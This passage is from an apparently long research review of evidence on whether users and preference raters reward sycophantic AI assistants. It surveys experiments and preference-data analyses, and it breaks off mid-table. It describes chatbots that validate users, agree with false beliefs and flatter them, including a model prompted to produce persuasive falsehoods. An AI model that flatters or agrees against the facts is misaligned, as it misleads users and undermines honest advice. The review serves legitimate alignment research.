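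Rathje and colleagues also found that validation accounted for how much people enjoyed a sycophantic chatbot, while its one-sided facts accounted for the change in their attitudes. This implies that a chatbot could acknowledge a user's concerns and still present evidence from both sides, which would keep much of the enjoyment and push people less towards extremes. It also weakens the claim that users reward agreement itself, since a balanced answer could provide some of what they enjoy.

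Participants' written comments in the *Science* experiments support the same conclusion as the political results. People often described the sycophantic assistant as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues add that people used such words about as often for the critical assistant. So participants thought agreement was about as objective as criticism. That is enough for the view to hold, because raters can't penalize a fault they don't notice.

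### Whether the comparison was too harsh

In the live chat, one assistant always approved and the other was instructed to find the user's behaviour morally unacceptable. Few people would want to return to the second, so part of the difference in ratings may be a penalty for harsh judgement rather than a reward for agreement. The experiments by Hall and Hart and by Rathje and colleagues have a similar weakness wherever they compare a validating chatbot with one built to challenge the user.

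A further problem with the live chat in study 3 is that nobody had judged who was at fault in the users' real conflicts, and the researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous, fairly minor ones. In many of them the user may have been mostly in the right. The critical assistant would then have been giving bad advice, and people who gave it low ratings could have been good judges of quality. In the four imagined disputes, forum users had blamed the person who posted, so there was some reason to call approval undeserved. Only those four disputes provide direct evidence on whether users prefer undeserved agreement.

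Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline. They explain that readers often took neutral replies as quiet approval. If someone describes what they did and asks what to do next, an assistant that only offers suggestions has accepted their account of events. If so, a comparison with a neutral assistant would understate how much users reward agreement, because both assistants would be agreeing to some degree.

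The later work by Ibrahim and colleagues does include a neutral assistant. A model drafted each reply with no instructions about taking sides, and a second pass removed any remaining validating language. In one of their experiments, 391 people discussed a personal problem with either this assistant or a sycophantic one. The sycophantic assistant scored higher on understanding and care (*d* = 0.54), on recognising the user's strengths (*d* = 0.73) and on giving certainty about what to do (*d* = 0.39). The difference on practical advice and new perspectives was negligible (*d* = 0.07).

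Agreement still has a clear advantage over neutrality, but mainly in how supported people feel. Some of the gap in quality ratings in the *Science* study therefore probably came from people marking down the critical reply. Removing every validating phrase also removes some ordinary politeness, so the edited neutral assistant may have sounded a little cold, which would exaggerate the benefit of agreement.

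How harmful sycophantic advice looks also depends on what it is compared with. In an additional study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that those who discussed a conflict once with a sycophantic assistant did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who discussed it with a neutral assistant. The large effects on apology and conviction reported in *Science* may come as much from the critical reply prompting people to reconsider as from the sycophantic one misleading them.

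For training, though, a harsh comparison is somewhat fair. When a user is in the wrong, a good answer has to say so, and it competes for ratings against answers that don't. If users penalize criticism, that lowers the honest answer's rating, even if they don't particularly like the agreeable one. The *Science* experiments can't show how large that penalty would be for criticism less blunt than "morally unacceptable".

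### Stated intentions and short conversations

Most of these results come from questionnaires, and participants in the *Science* study could not return to the assistant they had rated. The choice experiment is slightly better evidence because people had to pick one assistant over two others, but they were still only saying which one they would want to continue with. Rathje and colleagues came closer to measuring behaviour when they found that people chose to interact with the sycophantic chatbots.

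The contact was also brief, with a single reply in studies 2a and 2b and eight turns in the live chat. As with flattery between people, familiarity might weaken the effect. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this over three weeks by assigning 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about possibly unwise things they had done or were considering, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

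Throughout the three weeks, people with the sycophantic assistant felt better understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than people with the neutral or challenging one. Although the assistants kept no memory of earlier conversations, people felt increasingly understood over time. This feeling grew faster with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one, widening the gap between the two.

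The helpfulness ratings are notable because the comparison includes a neutral assistant as well as a critical one. They suggest that with repeated use people come to see an agreeable assistant as more useful, even though those who chose one after a few minutes didn't single out its usefulness.

Compared with the neutral assistant, the sycophantic assistant also narrowed the gap between people's inclination to seek advice from the AI and from friends and family. The effect was small, at 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (*d* = 0.19). Feeling understood statistically accounted for 59% of it and the perceived helpfulness of the conversations for 48%, but these shares overlap, so they can't be added. Feeling more certain did not explain the effect.

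Three weeks is still short compared with the months or years for which people use these products, and participants could not switch to another assistant. The study's one measure of what people did, rather than what they said, was whether they kept coming back. About 16% of those with an assistant failed to complete all 12 sessions, and the rate did not differ significantly between the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions. But the researchers paid a $10 bonus for finishing, which may have kept people talking to an assistant they would otherwise have abandoned.

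## The view that users reward respect and punish obvious flattery

Several of the experiments behind the first view compared an assistant that sided with users to one that agreed with them less and also acknowledged them less. People who rated the second assistant lower may have disliked being contradicted, or they may have felt that it hadn't taken in what they said. According to the rival view, much of users' apparent preference for agreement is a preference for being heard, and users trust an assistant less once they recognise that it is flattering them.

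If the first claim is right, an assistant could correct mistaken users without losing much in ratings, as long as it showed that it had understood them.

### Rewriting criticism without changing the verdict

In September 2026, Isley and colleagues tested this claim with replies to posts from a Reddit forum about everyday disputes. Every reply told the poster they were in the wrong. The replies differed in conversational receptiveness, which the researchers increased by having a language model rewrite them.

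The rewriting followed four habits that psychologists abbreviate as HEAR: hedging claims, emphasising agreement, acknowledging the other person's perspective, and reframing statements in positive terms. For human-written comments, the model had to keep the original reasons and state the verdict just as clearly. It had to restate one view that the poster had expressed, and it could write "I agree" only about points the poster had made. It could drop sarcasm and trick questions, but it could not accept an excuse or soften the verdict.

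The instructions include an example about reserved parking spaces at shops. The poster called them a publicity stunt because they usually stood empty, and a commenter replied that they help people collecting orders, parents with young children and pregnant women. The rewritten comment still opens with "You're in the wrong". It then acknowledges that the spaces "often sit empty and can feel like a PR stunt", and repeats the commenter's reasons.

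Isley and colleagues showed pairs of original and rewritten replies to 200 people in the United States. Each participant read five disputes and said whether the poster was in the wrong, then saw the two replies side by side and unlabeled. Participants rated the quality of each reply on a seven-point scale. They also said which reply the poster would be more likely to listen to, and which commenter they would rather consult about a problem of their own, on scales from −2 (definitely the original) to 2 (definitely the rewrite). Humans had written the original reply for 50 of the 100 disputes, and language models for the other 50.

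The table gives the average advantage of the rewritten reply, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Human-written original | Model-written original |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1.50 (1.33 to 1.67) | 0.13 (0.02 to 0.24) |
| Quality, among raters who blamed the poster | 1.66 (1.45 to 1.86) | 0.12 (−0.03 to 0.28) |
| Poster more likely to listen | 1.00 (0.90 to 1.09) | 0.24 (0.14 to 0.34) |
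| Rater would rather ask for advice | 0.99 (0.89 to 1.08) | 0.20 (0.09 to 0.30) |

The gain of 1.50 points for human-written comments is larger than any effect of a favourable verdict in the *Science* experiments. Sympathy for the poster can't explain this gain, because raters who blamed the poster liked the rewritten comments at least as much as other raters did.

### Why model-written replies gained so little

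Isley and colleagues suggest that there was less room to improve the models' replies because they were already courteous. On average, the model-written originals were 1.4 standard deviations more receptive than the human-written ones. Across all 100 disputes, the more receptive the original reply was, the less raters preferred the rewrite. On the question about listening, their preference fell by 0.35 points for each standard deviation increase in the original's receptiveness.

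Multiplying 1.4 by 0.35 gives about 0.5, roughly two-thirds of the 0.76-point difference between human-written and model-written replies on that question. This probably overstates how much of the difference the explanation accounts for. The researchers fitted a single line to both kinds of reply, so any other difference between Reddit comments and model answers also affects the line's slope.

The two kinds of reply were also rewritten under different instructions. The instructions for model-written replies were shorter and gave no worked example, and they raised receptiveness by 2.2 standard deviations, compared with 2.7 for the human comments. Human comments on this forum can also be harsh, so some of the 1.50 points may have come from removing insults and clumsy sentences rather than from showing the poster that someone had listened. Isley and colleagues acknowledge that the rewrites may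 have been more fluent as well as more receptive.

The 0.13 figure is more relevant to AI products, because their users read text written by a model. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated the quality of GPT-4o's favourable verdicts between 0.46 and 0.90 points higher than that of its unfavourable ones. The designs differ too much for an exact comparison, but once an answer is as polite as a current model makes it, a favourable verdict seems to raise ratings several times as much as more courtesy does.

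A supporter of the rival view could answer that models have already learned to be courteous because users reward it, leaving little room for improvement. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. No reply told the poster that they had done nothing wrong, so raters never had to choose between respect and agreement. The raters were also judging criticism of somebody else. A poster who had just been told they were at fault might care more than a bystander about feeling understood, or might care only about the verdict.

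### When courtesy changes the verdict

It can be hard to make a model's manner more receptive without also making it agree more with the user. Isley and colleagues gave two models with less receptive default styles, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, a description of receptiveness and told them to follow it while keeping their own judgement. Both became more receptive, but also more lenient towards the user.

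The researchers measured leniency by giving a model the same dispute twice, once in the user's own words and once as a story about "Person A". Each pair of answers scored 1 if the model blamed the user less in the first version, 0 if it blamed the user more, and 0.5 if the verdict was the same. An average of 0.5 means the model blamed the user less as often as it blamed the user more. The instruction to be receptive raised Claude's average from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini's from 0.49 to 0.54.

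Having the model write its ordinary answer first and then rewrite it to be more receptive largely prevented this. Receptiveness rose by 1.4 standard deviations for Claude and 2.1 for Gemini, while their leniency scores ended at 0.48 and 0.50.

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) found that models trained to sound warmer were more likely to go along with false beliefs. For example, most models will tell a user that coughing does not stop a heart attack, but one trained for warmth may start by calling the idea interesting. If warmth and agreement tend to occur together in the answers people rate, training on those ratings could reward agreement even if users only wanted warmth.

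### Measuring whether people notice flattery

The claim that visible flattery reduces trust depends on what users perceive, which the tests Batzner and colleagues reviewed did not measure. In those tests, researchers present the model with a user who has a particular background, ask it "Are you sure?", put misleading words in the question, pair an image with a false description, or have a second model judge the answers. Batzner and colleagues recommend that such studies use a more modest term, like "agreeableness bias".

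Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, did ask people. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write replies to descriptions of conflicts, at five levels of validation:

| Level | Label | Attitude to the user's perspective | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Critical | Questions or criticises it | Corrective, challenging |
| 1 | Neutral | Neither supports nor opposes it | Objective, impersonal |
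| 2 | Affirmative | Supports it to a limited extent | Polite, mildly warm |
| 3 | Sycophantic | Sides with it and reinforces it | Strongly approving |
| 4 | Hyper-sycophantic | Endorses it completely and glorifies it | Effusive, deferential |

After screening, the study had 501 responses to a questionnaire about personal conflicts and 502 to one about conflicts at work. Participants read scenarios, each with a reply from an AI assistant, and rated the assistant on seven-point scales. Six questions measured perceived sycophancy, including whether the praise felt exaggerated and whether the assistant would have agreed even if the user had clearly been in the wrong.

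Perceived sycophancy rose with each level, especially from affirmative to sycophantic. Trust and perceived competence rose from critical replies to neutral or affirmative ones, then fell when replies became sycophantic or hyper-sycophantic. The fall was clearest in work conflicts and disagreements about tasks.

Ratings of warmth also tended to peak at the affirmative level, except in personal conflicts about relationships, where they rose again for the most effusive replies. People who feel hurt may take extravagant support as kindness even when they can tell it is extravagant.

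People trusted critical replies less than neutral or mildly supportive ones, which weakens the idea that users accept criticism as long as it is honest. But trust did not keep rising as replies became more validating, as it would have if users rewarded validation without limit. This second result is better evidence for the view that users reward respect and punish obvious flattery.

However, people noticed the flattery much more than they punished it. A rough conversion of the reported test statistics suggests that the level of validation accounted for about 25% of the variation in perceived sycophancy, but less than 3% of the variation in either trust or perceived competence. The questions may also have made people more suspicious. Someone repeatedly asked whether an assistant's praise felt exaggerated will probably start looking for exaggeration, which ordinary users have no particular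 reason to do.

The participants were reading about other people's conflicts, so they had less reason to welcome the praise than the person being praised would. The levels also differed in both tone and degree of support, so trust could have fallen more because of the gushing language than because of the one-sided agreement.

### When compliments make agreement look false

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied praise and agreement separately in a live chat. They had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o, typically for about six minutes. Every version started with a balanced overview and asked for the user's opinion. Two of them then argued for the user's side, while the other two kept giving both benefits and drawbacks. Within each pair, one version was warm and full of praise, and the other was formal and gave none.

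The researchers asked whether the assistant had seemed artificial, insincere or merely eager to please, and reversed the scores so that a higher number means more authentic. The averages, on a seven-point scale, were:

| | Keeps a balanced position | Moves to the user's position |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Agreement made the complimentary assistant seem less authentic and the neutral one more authentic. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept a single friendly signal without much thought but question the motive when they see several together, much as in the ingratiator's dilemma.

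Participants' comments fit this account. Of the roughly 56 people who used the assistant that both praised and agreed, 26 expressed scepticism, and one compared it to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. Ten complained that it added little of substance. Thirteen people in the study said they liked it when an assistant showed them other viewpoints while also acknowledging theirs, as the rival view would predict.

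Some people who used the neutral assistant took its agreement as a compliment to their reasoning. One man noticed that the chatbot was agreeing with him but thought this was because he was making good points, not because of its programming.

Sun and Wang conclude that combining praise with a shifting opinion lowers trust, but their evidence for this is indirect. They report that the combination lowered authenticity and that authenticity was linked to trust, but they don't report average trust in the four groups. Complimentary assistants, however, gave people a stronger sense of social contact, which was linked to higher trust, and assistants that moved to the user's side caused less irritation and resistance. An assistant that did both could therefore have lost trust by seeming fake and regained some or all of it by being pleasant.

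The result for authenticity is fairly fragile, with a p-value of 0.033. With 224 people in four groups, an experiment can reliably detect an interaction only if the effect of agreement differs between the two manners by about 0.75 standard deviations. Sun and Wang found a difference of about 0.6.

### An assistant that repeats the user's guess

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) tested whether people would keep using a sycophantic assistant. Carro asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Participants guessed first and then gave a final answer. In between, they had to consult an assistant on the first question and could choose whether to do so on the other two. Half of them used the standard ChatGPT, and half used a version instructed to agree with their guesses.

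In the ChatGPT group, 47 of 50 people (94%) used the assistant and followed its answer all three times, compared with 29 of 50 (58%) in the sycophantic group. Self-reported trust in language models rose in the ChatGPT group and fell in the sycophantic group, though no item on the five-point scale fell by more than one point.

People may have abandoned the sycophantic assistant because it was useless, rather than because they reject sycophancy. The questions had correct answers, and ChatGPT had the advantage of answering them itself. To test this explanation, Carro told half of each group the right answer after every question. In the sycophantic group, self-reported trust fell significantly among those who learned the answers (p = 0.002) but not among those who didn't (p = 0.26). This suggests that being misled caused much of the loss of trust, although with only 25 people in each half, the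 study could have missed a real fall among those who weren't told the answers.

Carro puts more weight on what people said. Of the 25 who never learned the answers, 16 used the sycophantic assistant throughout. Fifteen of them still described its answers as neither reliable nor accurate, and 12 gave its habit of agreeing as the reason. So some people distrust an assistant's agreement without being shown that its answers are wrong. But they kept using the assistant, so a company that tracked usage would have counted them as satisfied.

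"Following" a sycophantic assistant is an odd measure of trust, because people only had to keep their first guess. Carro also rejected 70 further participants, some because they hadn't followed instructions and others because the sycophantic assistant had given an accurate answer. With those accurate answers removed, the assistant in the study agreed more consistently than a real product would.

### How users detect sycophancy, and why some welcome it

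Many users notice flattery outside the laboratory, where nobody tells them to look for it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, written between July and December 2025.

The easiest sign to spot was praise in the opening line, such as "Beautiful" or "Perfect" in reply to a routine technical question. Other users ran small experiments. A startup founder proposed deliberately bad business ideas, and ChatGPT supported them. Some people gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini and got criticism where ChatGPT had offered praise. Others asked the same question in different ways and found that the answer changed to suit the wording.

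Most of these methods take effort or prior knowledge. Anyone can see praise in the first line of an answer, but unjustified agreement is visible mainly to people who already know the subject. For example, a person can catch an assistant praising a bad business plan only if they know the plan is bad. The founder's test worked because the mistakes were deliberate, so it wouldn't help someone who sincerely believes in a flawed plan.

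Some users who noticed the flattery wrote instructions telling ChatGPT to challenge them, a topic that came up in about 8% of the discussions. Others learned to skip the compliments, switched to another assistant, or stopped discussing personal matters with AI. One person had pursued a project because of ChatGPT's encouragement and lost all motivation after realising how little that encouragement had meant.

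Others were grateful for the validation. Noshin and colleagues found that these were often people dealing with trauma, low self-esteem, or little support from family and friends. Some compared the assistant's manner to the "unconditional positive regard" that the psychotherapist Carl Rogers considered essential to therapy. A user who said they worked in mental health praised GPT-4o for telling people in distress that getting this far was already remarkable. Many of these users saw such replies as friendly rather than sycophantic, and some complained when ChatGPT became colder.

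The researchers estimated that about 9.5% of the discussions expressed negative feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour, and about 10% expressed positive ones. They matched posts against lists of keywords and emotional words, a method that misses sarcasm and doesn't separate praise for flattery from praise for a way of turning it off. The figures are therefore too crude to show which group is larger. People who post on a ChatGPT forum also don't represent all users, since those who never noticed the flattery had no reason to write about it.

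### Whether the flattery was too obvious

Defenders of the first view can reply that these experiments tested flattery that is easy to notice. Carro concedes that the sycophantic assistant was "highly exaggerated", and that this makes it hard to tell whether people objected to its tone or its substance. Yu and Rau's highest level of flattery glorifies the user. Sun and Wang made their four assistants as different from one another as they could, so that participants would notice the differences.

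They may not have succeeded. When participants rated how complimentary the assistants were, the complimentary ones averaged 4.97 and the neutral ones 4.81. That 0.16-point difference is too small to fit the significance test Sun and Wang report, so one of the figures may be wrong. If the averages are right, participants barely noticed the complimentary manner, even though it was designed to be unmistakable.

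Default models tend to agree more subtly. Stanford University notes in its account of the *Science* study that the models rarely told users outright that they were "right" and instead supported them in neutral, academic-sounding language. In the same account, Dan Jurafsky, the senior author, says users know that models flatter them but don't realise that the flattery makes them more self-centred and morally dogmatic. People can apparently know that models flatter them and still miss it in the answer they are reading.

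Sun and Wang's own results support this reply. Their neutral assistant that moved to the user's side scored slightly higher for authenticity than any of the others, and its behaviour resembles the quiet agreement that worries Cheng and colleagues. In the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*, Sun says that people often recognise excessive flattery but find subtle changes of opinion much harder to detect. If so, punishing obvious flattery would teach a model to stop complimenting users while still agreeing with them.

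Yu and Rau offer some evidence of how sycophantic real products are. They had ten current models respond to 20 real conflicts without style instructions, then had the same models score the answers for sycophancy. Average scores were mostly low to moderate, although three models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored above 4.3 on the seven-point scale. Models don't score exactly as people do, so these scores can't be matched directly to the human results, but they suggest that many default answers fall below the effusive levels at which people's trust declined.

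Warmer wording did not remove the advantage of a favourable verdict in the *Science* experiment. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes changing the tone as one of two commonly proposed countermeasures that didn't work. If users mainly wanted kindness, a kind tone should have made more difference.

But that experiment tested friendliness, which differs from the receptiveness that Isley and colleagues studied. A reader can find a reply friendly and still feel that it ignored their side of the story. A reply has to state what the poster thinks to show that they have been heard, as the comment about the parking spaces did. The *Science* result is therefore evidence against the idea that a warm tone is enough, but it provides little evidence about acknowledgement.

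Nor does obvious flattery exist only in laboratories. The Reddit users who complained about opening compliments in late 2025 were describing an ordinary product.

### Varying agreement and manner in one conversation

To separate the effects of agreement and manner, an experiment would vary each independently in the same live conversation. Users would describe a problem of their own. The assistant would either support or dispute their judgement, and either acknowledge their perspective or not, which gives four versions.

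Comparing a curt answer that agrees with a considerate one that disagrees would best separate the two views. Suppose agreement adds *a* points to a rating and acknowledgement adds *h*. The curt answer's rating then exceeds the considerate one's by *a* − *h*. The *Science* experiments give a value of *a* between 0.46 and 0.90 for quality ratings. The rewriting experiment gives an *h* of 0.13 if the starting point is a typical model's answer and 1.50 if it is a typical Reddit comment. The curt answer would rate higher if *h* were 0.13 but much lower if it were 1.50, so the result would depend heavily on how curt that answer was. An experiment meant to inform developers would have to base the level of curtness on what assistants actually write.

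Sun and Wang's experiment already has this structure, but it can't settle the matter. Its topic was self-driving cars, on which an assistant can take either side without being wrong, and few people have as much at stake in that topic as in a quarrel with a friend. The friendly versions of the assistant offered praise, which is different from acknowledgement, and the neutral versions were also more formal. A better test would use problems on which independent judges had already reached a verdict, and would vary praise as a third factor to separate its effect from that of acknowledgement.

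The experiment would also have to keep the assistant's verdict fixed while changing its manner. Simple instructions don't guarantee this, as the results with Claude and Gemini showed, but writing each reply first and adjusting its manner afterwards would help. The experiment would need many more participants than Sun and Wang had. Detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation in the effect of agreement between the two manners would take about 2,000.

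## Whether agreeable answers still win when they are wrong

When the user is right, the agreeing answer should win under both views, because it is also the accurate one. When the user is wrong, it should still win if people reward agreement whatever the facts, but a courteous correction should beat it if they mostly reward accuracy and respect. In the earlier sum, the outcome depends on whether *a*, the value of agreement, is larger than *b*, the value of accuracy.

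### What raters chose in the founding study

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that all five assistants they tested were sycophantic. Developers had trained them partly on human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in one collection of that feedback, the helpfulness portion of HH-RLHF.

For the analysis of 23 features mentioned earlier, GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair. Each comparison became a number φ: +1 if the first answer had more of the feature, −1 if it had less, and 0 if the two were about equal. A logistic regression then estimated a weight α for each feature:

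P(first answer preferred) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

The function σ turns the sum into a probability, and a sum of zero gives 50%. A positive weight on a feature means raters tended to choose answers with more of it when the other features were equal.

Using 23 features, the regression correctly predicted the rater's choice in 71.3% of the pairs held back from the fitting. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data was about as accurate, at roughly 72%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, even when the researchers left out parts of the data or dropped other features, although an authoritative tone was sometimes more predictive. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

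None of these effects was large. A single feature changed the chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points, so an answer that matched the user's beliefs better but was otherwise equal would win at most about 56% of the time (*d* ≈ 0.2).

The regression can't show whether raters still prefer agreement when the user is wrong, because it gives agreement the same weight whether the user is right or wrong. It also relies on GPT-4 to identify truthful answers. Many users in HH-RLHF make valid claims, so where a rater recognised a truthful answer that GPT-4 missed, the regression could attribute to agreement a preference that was for accuracy.

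### Corrections against convincing falsehoods

For a more direct test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions. In each case an imaginary user stated the misconception and asked for a comment, and the researchers prepared three kinds of answer:

- a bare denial, such as "I don't think that's right"
- a correction that explained why the user was wrong
- a persuasive paragraph that supported the misconception

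They sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability Anthropic's model Claude 2 gave to each being true. The easiest level includes the belief that sound can travel through a vacuum, and the hardest includes the belief that the sun looks yellow from space.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the falsehood above the bare denial for 95% of the misconceptions. It may have favoured the falsehood for its detail, since the falsehood came with a full paragraph of argument and the denial was one curt sentence. The explained correction usually scored higher than the falsehood, but at the hardest level the falsehood still scored higher 45% of the time.

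For each pair, five crowdworkers then chose between the falsehood and the explained correction, without being allowed to look anything up. They usually chose the correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder.

These workers did well on easy misconceptions and worse on hard ones, which suggests that they wanted the truth but couldn't always recognise it. If they had simply liked agreement, they would have chosen the agreeing answer about as often for both. But the misconceptions were somebody else's, so the test measures how well people detect a falsehood more than how much they enjoy hearing that they are right.

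The design also favoured the falsehood. To see how ratings would hold up against a skilled persuader, the researchers instructed a model to deceive, then used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts. They describe this selection only for the falsehoods.

Ranking statements by how likely they seem to be true creates a less obvious problem, because any that really are true, or at least arguable, will end up in the hardest level. That level includes the claims that there is a sleep loss epidemic and that processed food has made people's diets worse than they used to be. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some of the misconceptions they used may be true, so a vote for the agreeing answer at this level was not always a mistake.

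### Preference data sorted by whether the user was right

In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta separated users who were right from users who were wrong in real preference data. A language model first labelled the validity of the user's claims, then rated the answer's agreeableness on a seven-step scale from a strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). Steps in between include asking a clarifying question, staying neutral and leaving out a relevant concern.

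The grader flags answers that fail to challenge a claim that needed correcting as inappropriate agreement, and answers that strongly challenge a valid claim as inappropriate pushback. Its judgements matched those of a majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 answers, and those of a panel of five experts on 93% of another 99.

The researchers took up to 50,000 examples from each of HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. The table shows how the preferred answer compared with the rejected one.

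| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Margin (points) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Number of pairs | 18,060 | 12,759 | 32,891 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in both Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. With each of two other language models as the grader, the more agreeable answer also won more often than it lost in every collection, by the smallest margin in Community Alignment.

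These totals include many users who deserved agreement. The next table gives the margin in percentage points for different kinds of claim.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
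| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, agreement helped much more when the user was right, with a margin of 14.5 points for valid factual claims and only 3.4 for invalid moral ones. The pattern was reversed in Chatbot Arena, where the margin was largest for invalid moral claims. If ties were as common for those claims as in the rest of Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable answer won about 74% of the untied pairs. In Community Alignment, it lost slightly more often than it won.

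The figures for single kinds of claim are much less certain than the totals, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues report any group with more than 100 pairs. With 100 pairs, half of them tied, a margin of 23.4 points would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±13 points. The margin in Chatbot Arena would still be clearly positive with that few pairs, but the true margins behind +3.4 and −2.3 could easily both be zero.

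The labels are also fairly coarse. Each conversation gets the validity label of its least valid claim, and the average Chatbot Arena conversation contains 2.5 claims. Some conversations in the invalid moral group may therefore contain a reasonable moral claim and a false factual one.

### How often inappropriate agreement won

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also compared how often preferred and rejected answers showed inappropriate agreement. The margins were only +2.3 points in HH-RLHF, +2.0 in Chatbot Arena and +0.1 in Community Alignment. They conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because people generally prefer agreement.

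But these margins are small mainly because both answers usually received the same flag, as they did in 80% of Chatbot Arena pairs. The published percentages can also be used to look only at pairs in which exactly one answer had the fault. The table shows how often raters chose the faulty answer in those pairs.

| Fault | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate agreement | 58% | 55% | 50% |
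| Inappropriate pushback | 41% | 26% | 39% |

Wrongly agreeing with the user and wrongly challenging them both make an answer worse, so raters who cared only about accuracy would choose either kind of answer less than half the time. Answers that wrongly challenged the user did win less than half the time, but answers that wrongly agreed won at least half the time in all three collections, and a little more than half in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The reward gap *a* − *b* therefore seems to be slightly above zero in those two collections and about zero in Community Alignment.

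This is some of the best evidence that undeserved agreement can win, though only by a small margin. Errors by the grader would pull all these percentages towards 50%, and errors are likely. The default grader flagged 42% of a shared set of answers for inappropriate agreement, while the other two flagged 31% and 32%, and its judgements of individual answers matched theirs only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.39 and 0.52). The two answers in a pair also differ in fluency, length and much else, so an answer that wrongly agreed may have won because it was better written.

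### Why the collections disagree

The collections contain different kinds of conversations. About 92% of the HH-RLHF examples include a factual claim and only 13% a moral one. In Community Alignment, 30% include a moral claim and 37% a claim about the user's own character or abilities. Chatbot Arena has more invalid claims than HH-RLHF, and more users who seem hostile to disagreement. But these differences can't fully explain the results for invalid moral claims, because that comparison is between similar kinds of claims.

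It probably also matters whether raters are judging answers to their own claims. Research on flattery between people would predict that Chatbot Arena voters, whose own claims are at issue, favour agreement more than HH-RLHF workers, who only imagine being the user. The results for serious topics fit this. As the stakes rose from low to high, the margin for agreeable answers grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Real users may want support most when a matter is important to them, while people imagining themselves as the user may become more careful.

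Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the margin was small in Community Alignment because the project's focus on values made annotators think harder about whether an answer was appropriate. The mix of languages doesn't seem to be the reason, because the margin was also close to zero (+0.7) in the English-language part.

Even in Community Alignment, wrong agreement sometimes wins. Among its American annotators, the margin for agreeing with invalid factual claims was +10.1 points, though this comes from 375 pairs, or only about 125 separate choices. The same annotators apparently liked agreement about a person's character less, since the margin for contested claims that users made about themselves was −14.2.

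In Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable answer lost by 3.5 points when users had made an invalid claim but seemed open to disagreement. This is the result most favorable to the rival view, and it suggests that users who signal that they want an honest answer may well reward one. The large margin for agreeable answers to invalid moral claims could then come mostly from users who had already made up their minds or who disliked being lectured. An answer that lectures is both disagreeing and impolite, and the grader's scale of agreeableness doesn't separate the two.

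### Validation, hedging and accepted premises

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined preference data for *ELEPHANT*, their benchmark for social sycophancy. The data included answers to 1,445 requests for advice from three collections (LMSys, UltraFeedback and PRISM) and 10,000 random pairs from HH-RLHF. A language model checked whether each answer validated the user's feelings or perspective, whether it gave vague suggestions instead of clear guidance, and whether it accepted the user's framing of the problem without question.

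| | Advice: preferred | Advice: rejected | HH-RLHF: preferred | HH-RLHF: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Indirectness | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accepts the framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

For yes-or-no labels like these, the difference between the two rates equals a win–loss margin, so the results are comparable with those from Meta. The margins were +5 and +1 points for validation and +4 and +6 for indirectness. All four were statistically significant, but the two margins for framing were not.

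Cheng and colleagues conclude that raters in preference datasets favour social sycophancy. Raters did favour some forms of it, but the study didn't separate requests that deserved validation from those that didn't, and comforting someone in trouble is often the right response. Raters did not favour accepting a flawed premise, the form closest to agreeing with a user who is wrong. In HH-RLHF, their preference for hedging was clearer than their preference for validation, perhaps because a vague answer gives a rater less to object to.

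### Models before and after they learn from preferences

If raters tend to reward wrong agreement, models should become more willing to give up correct answers after learning from preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. Before learning from preferences, each model learned to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. The table shows how often the models were sycophantic before and after the preference stage.

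| | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
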